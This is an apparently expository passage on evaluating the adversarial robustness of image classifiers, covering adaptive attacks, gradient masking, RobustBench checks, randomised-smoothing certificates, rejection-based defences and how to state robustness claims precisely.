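AutoAttack runs the same set of attacks on every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence, based on how that defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that the design of adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

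A later case shows how large the difference can be. The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence adds noise to copies of an image at several resolutions and classifies them from several layers of a network. It combines the results with a rule called CrossMax, which normalises the layers' scores and takes the third highest for each class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked this defence on 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, strengthening the attack one step at a time.

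| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, with images built against a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over many random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |

The robustness score was 10.9% when an image counted as broken if either this attack or a similar APGD attack broke it. With 100 images, the sampling error is about six points, which is small compared with the fifty-point fall. Removing CrossMax while building the attack strengthened it more than any other single change, so much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

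The defence's gradients also looked meaningful to people, and its designers had offered this as evidence of robustness. Srinivas and colleagues found such gradients in robust networks, but their presence does not show that a network is robust.

To avoid cases like this, RobustBench excludes networks whose gradients are mostly zero, networks with random components and networks that run an optimisation for every prediction. These restrictions help, but adaptive attacks have still lowered several scores. MeanSparse adds a step to the leading network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first. An attack that uses a smooth substitute for the added step when computing gradients lowers the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. Another entry, built on an older robust network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%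 when attackers reused adversarial images made to fool that older network.

A lead of one or two points under AutoAttack is weak evidence of progress if the newer method adds a component that could disturb gradients. The leading entry has no such component, and its best known robust accuracy matches its AutoAttack accuracy of 73.71%. That makes the figure more credible, although a leaderboard records only the attacks that somebody has tried and submitted.

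### Checks that reveal a weak test

A weak test can miss a complete collapse. Pan's collapsed network, for example, scored 86% against three-step PGD. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) lists ways to catch such mistakes, mostly by comparing one attack with another.

- **More steps.** Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the attack had not finished.
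- **Restarts.** New random starting points should change little. For k-Winners-Take-All, running Square Attack 30 times instead of once, alongside APGD, lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.
- **Attacks without gradients.** They have less information, so they should do worse than gradient attacks, and on almost every individual image too. RobustBench flags an entry if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished.
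- **Larger radii.** Success should rise with the budget and eventually reach 100%. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can score above 10% on ten equally common classes. A higher score at that radius means the attack is failing.
- **Held-out families.** Rotations, fog and noise test whether a defence does anything beyond its stated family.

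Unlike the others, the last check tests for robustness beyond what the designers claimed. A network that fails on rotated images may still have exactly the $\ell_\infty$ robustness they claimed. Carlini and colleagues regard such a failure as useful to know but not as a break of the defence. They also warn against treating the list as proof of good practice, since a useless defence could pass every item.

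Evaluators can also test the attack itself. Zhang and colleagues did this by retraining a network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then running the attack on the retrained network. The attack in the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere" found these planted examples only 60% of the time, so its failure to find others was weak evidence of robustness.

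An attack can exceed its perturbation limit by mistake. In the first version of their report, some of the same researchers measured each stage's budget from the output of the previous stage, which let perturbations grow to ten times the limit. The defence's designer found the bug. The researchers now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program, which takes little effort and would have caught the bug.

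### Certificates

A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that no allowed change alters the label, so it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. One RobustBench entry is certified robust on 32.24% of test images, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correctly classified. Its true robust accuracy must lie between these two figures, which differ by 40 images in 10,000.

However, that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, less than half the leading entry's figure. Nobody has a useful lower bound on the leading entry's robust accuracy, so the true value could in principle be anywhere below 73.71%.

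Randomised smoothing gives certificates for large networks by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and returns the label that the network $f$ gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority label can't change within an $\ell_2$ radius of

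$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label under the noise, $p_B$ is that of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the runner-up takes all the remaining probability, $R$ is simply $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

If $\sigma = 0.25$ and 90% of the noisy copies get the label "horse", then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $R = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. No perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below 0.32 can change the majority label, whatever algorithm an attacker uses and however long it runs.

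The certificate does not cover a step of length 0.33. If the network's boundary is a flat surface at distance $D$ from the image, then $p_A = \Phi(D/\sigma)$, the formula returns exactly $D$, and a slightly longer step toward the boundary changes the label. A different network could have the same 90% and keep the label much further out, and we can't tell the two apart from the percentages alone.

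A certified radius of 0.32 guarantees protection against $\ell_\infty$ changes of only about 1.5/255, while the usual family allows changes up to 8/255. Covering that whole family would require a radius of 1.74 and a $p_A$ above $1 - 2 \times 10^{-12}$, which is too close to 1 to confirm by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all agree, a 99.9% confidence bound on $p_A$ gives a radius of 0.95. More noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify, and every prediction needs many passes through the network.

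As Carlini and colleagues point out, a certificate also covers only the examples it was proved for, and users usually care about other examples. Zhang, Chen and colleagues exploited this limitation in networks with certificates, using blind-spot attacks that changed the contrast of digits before perturbing them.

### Giving the outside a defined response

An empirical score and a certificate both cover only the perturbations in the chosen family. Some methods try to specify what the network should do outside that family, most simply by requiring its predictions to have low confidence.

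Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed this in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020). Ordinary adversarial training asks for the original label at full confidence everywhere in the family. Their method lowers the target as the perturbation grows:

$$\tilde{y}(\delta) = \lambda\, e_y + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

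Here $e_y$ puts all the probability on the correct class and $\mathbf{1}/K$ spreads it evenly over the $K$ classes. With ten classes and $\rho = 10$, the target for the correct class is 100% on the original image, 41% at a tenth of the training radius and about 10% from half the radius onwards. The training attack searches for the perturbation that makes the network most confident in a wrong class. In use, the system rejects any input on which the network's confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that the system rejects at most 1% of the natural images it would have classified correctly.

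The hope is that low confidence at the edge of the family of perturbations used in training will extend beyond it, since low confidence is easier to achieve there than a correct label. Stutz and colleagues trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but report more robustness than ordinary adversarial training to larger $\ell_\infty$ attacks, to $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ attacks (the last limits the number of changed pixels) and to images unrelated to the data. They also report higher accuracy on natural images. They tested the method with seven attacks designed to find confident errors, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. This is the right kind of attack because the system rejects low-confidence images. Standard AutoAttack is designed to find any change of label, so it could return many images that the system would reject.

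The network still learns low confidence only near the data. Hein and colleagues' theorem on rays applies to any ReLU network, so this one must also become confident somewhere far enough from the data, though perhaps not within the range of valid pixel values. Training influences the network's response beyond the perturbation family, but does not guarantee low confidence there.

A system that can reject inputs counts as robust if it either answers correctly or declines to answer, so its score isn't comparable with those on the leaderboard. An attacker who only wants to stop the system working can still succeed by causing rejections. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting how accuracy on clean data changes with the rejection threshold, and they note that in some uses a system must still classify inputs that are merely noisy.

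*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to test claims of robustness with rejection. Suppose a system labels an image $x$ correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within $\epsilon$ of it. Given an attacked image within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, we can search the attacked image's own $\epsilon/2$ neighbourhood for an input that the system accepts. At least one exists, because $x$ is in that neighbourhood. Any accepted input we find is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, so its label is correct. A system that is robust with rejection at 8/255 can therefore be turned into a classifier that is robust without rejection at 4/255, though the search makes it impractically slow. If a rejection method reportedly beats the best classifiers at half its radius by a wide margin, it was probably tested with a weak attack.

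Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that earlier work assigned no loss to rejections, even of images with barely visible changes. They assign a larger loss to rejecting an input when an attacker has altered it less. Their system accepts an input only if the network gives the same label to a nearby point chosen to change that label. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods, under adaptive attacks of familiar and new types.

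Ordinary adversarial training is a poor basis for rejecting inputs unlike the training data. Croce and colleagues found that $\ell_\infty$-trained networks were worse than normally trained ones at using confidence to separate CIFAR-10 images from images of other kinds. They were also badly underconfident, with stated confidence differing from accuracy by an average of 21 points, against 4 for a normally trained network. Rescaling the scores removed much of that difference. A network by Augustin and colleagues separated the images better than normally trained networks did, because its training lowered confidence on attacked images from outside the data. It kept 72.91% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, more than the other four CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at that radius. In this case, training for low confidence outside the data did not reduce robustness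 near it, but the method requires a second collection of images to represent inputs outside the data.

A different approach keeps the labels and tries to make the network's internal features steadier. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define the variation of a feature extractor $h$ over a family as

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta_1, \delta_2 \in \mathcal{S}} \|h(x + \delta_1) - h(x + \delta_2)\|\right]$$

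They prove a bound on the extra errors under a new, larger family of attacks. The bound depends on this variation, so they add the variation to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty improved robustness to attacks not used in training, but it requires a second search for the two most different points around each image.

The penalty can be computed only over the training family, so it helps when features that are steady inside the family are also steady outside, which is not guaranteed. For the toy function $f_c$ from the first section, the variation over the family is the same for every $c$, so the penalty would not constrain the response at the off-family point $(1, 0.5)$. Real networks are more constrained than the toy function, which may be why the method works at all.

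*MultiRobustBench* (Dai et al., 2023) later tested 16 defended networks on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Average robustness had improved over time, but every network did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. The multi-norm experiments showed that training on several families of attack protects against those families, but none of these methods has eliminated the vulnerability to other attacks.

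### The case for and against small norms

Attackers outside the laboratory don't measure their changes in $\ell_\infty$, but Carlini and colleagues argue that the norm is still worth studying because a claim has to be precise before anyone can refute it. The claim that a network is "robust to small changes" is either untestable or trivially false, whereas an attacker can disprove "robust to every change of at most 8/255 per pixel value" with one image, and two laboratories can compare results on it. Most of the corrections in this section were possible only because the original claims specified a norm and a radius.

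They add that a network without $\ell_p$ robustness will almost certainly lack robustness in more realistic settings too. That is plausible when the attacker has more freedom, since the changes allowed then include all those allowed under the $\ell_p$ limit. But the $\ell_p$ score may not rank networks correctly for other attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, had no $\ell_\infty$ robustness but beat the adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on average against unforeseen attacks.

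Croce and colleagues give more favourable evidence. On their leaderboard, networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to be more accurate on corrupted images and new test sets. These networks were often more accurate on ordinary images too, which could account for part of the correlation. Croce and colleagues describe small-norm robustness as necessary but not sufficient.

Justin Gilmer and colleagues object to the choice of problem. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), they argue that security research on a set of rules for attackers should give at least one convincing example of a real system where those rules hold. Such an example is hard to find for small-norm perturbations. Someone disguising malware needs the program to keep working but has no reason to keep the file similar to the original. An attacker who can choose the starting image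 often needs no perturbation at all. The leading network mislabels 6.32% of natural test images, so an attacker who submits 20 unrelated photographs has about a 73% chance that at least one is mislabelled.

The objection is strong against papers that present an $\ell_\infty$ score as protection for a deployed system, but weaker against papers with other aims. Carlini and colleagues also list worst-case reliability and comparison with human vision as reasons to study adversarial examples, and neither requires a realistic attacker. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a billion inputs, whereas a directed search may find it quickly. A small, exactly defined family of perturbations is a sensible place to start such a search, as long as nobody assumes the result holds for other families.

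### Wording a claim

A robustness claim should let a reader repeat the test and see where it ends. It needs the data, the norm and radius, the attacks with their settings, whether anyone tried an adaptive attack, and whether the figure is an upper or a lower bound. For a system that rejects inputs, it also needs the threshold and the share of natural and attacked images rejected. For the leading entry, such a claim could read:

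This network correctly labels 93.68% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack, and 73.71% when AutoAttack, with full access to the network, may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The second figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against all such changes. The leaderboard lists no attack that lowers it, and we have no proof of a lower bound. Training used ten-step PGD within the same limits. Both figures describe one trained network, which never rejects an input. They do not cover larger changes, other norms, rotations, weather effects or photographs from other sources.
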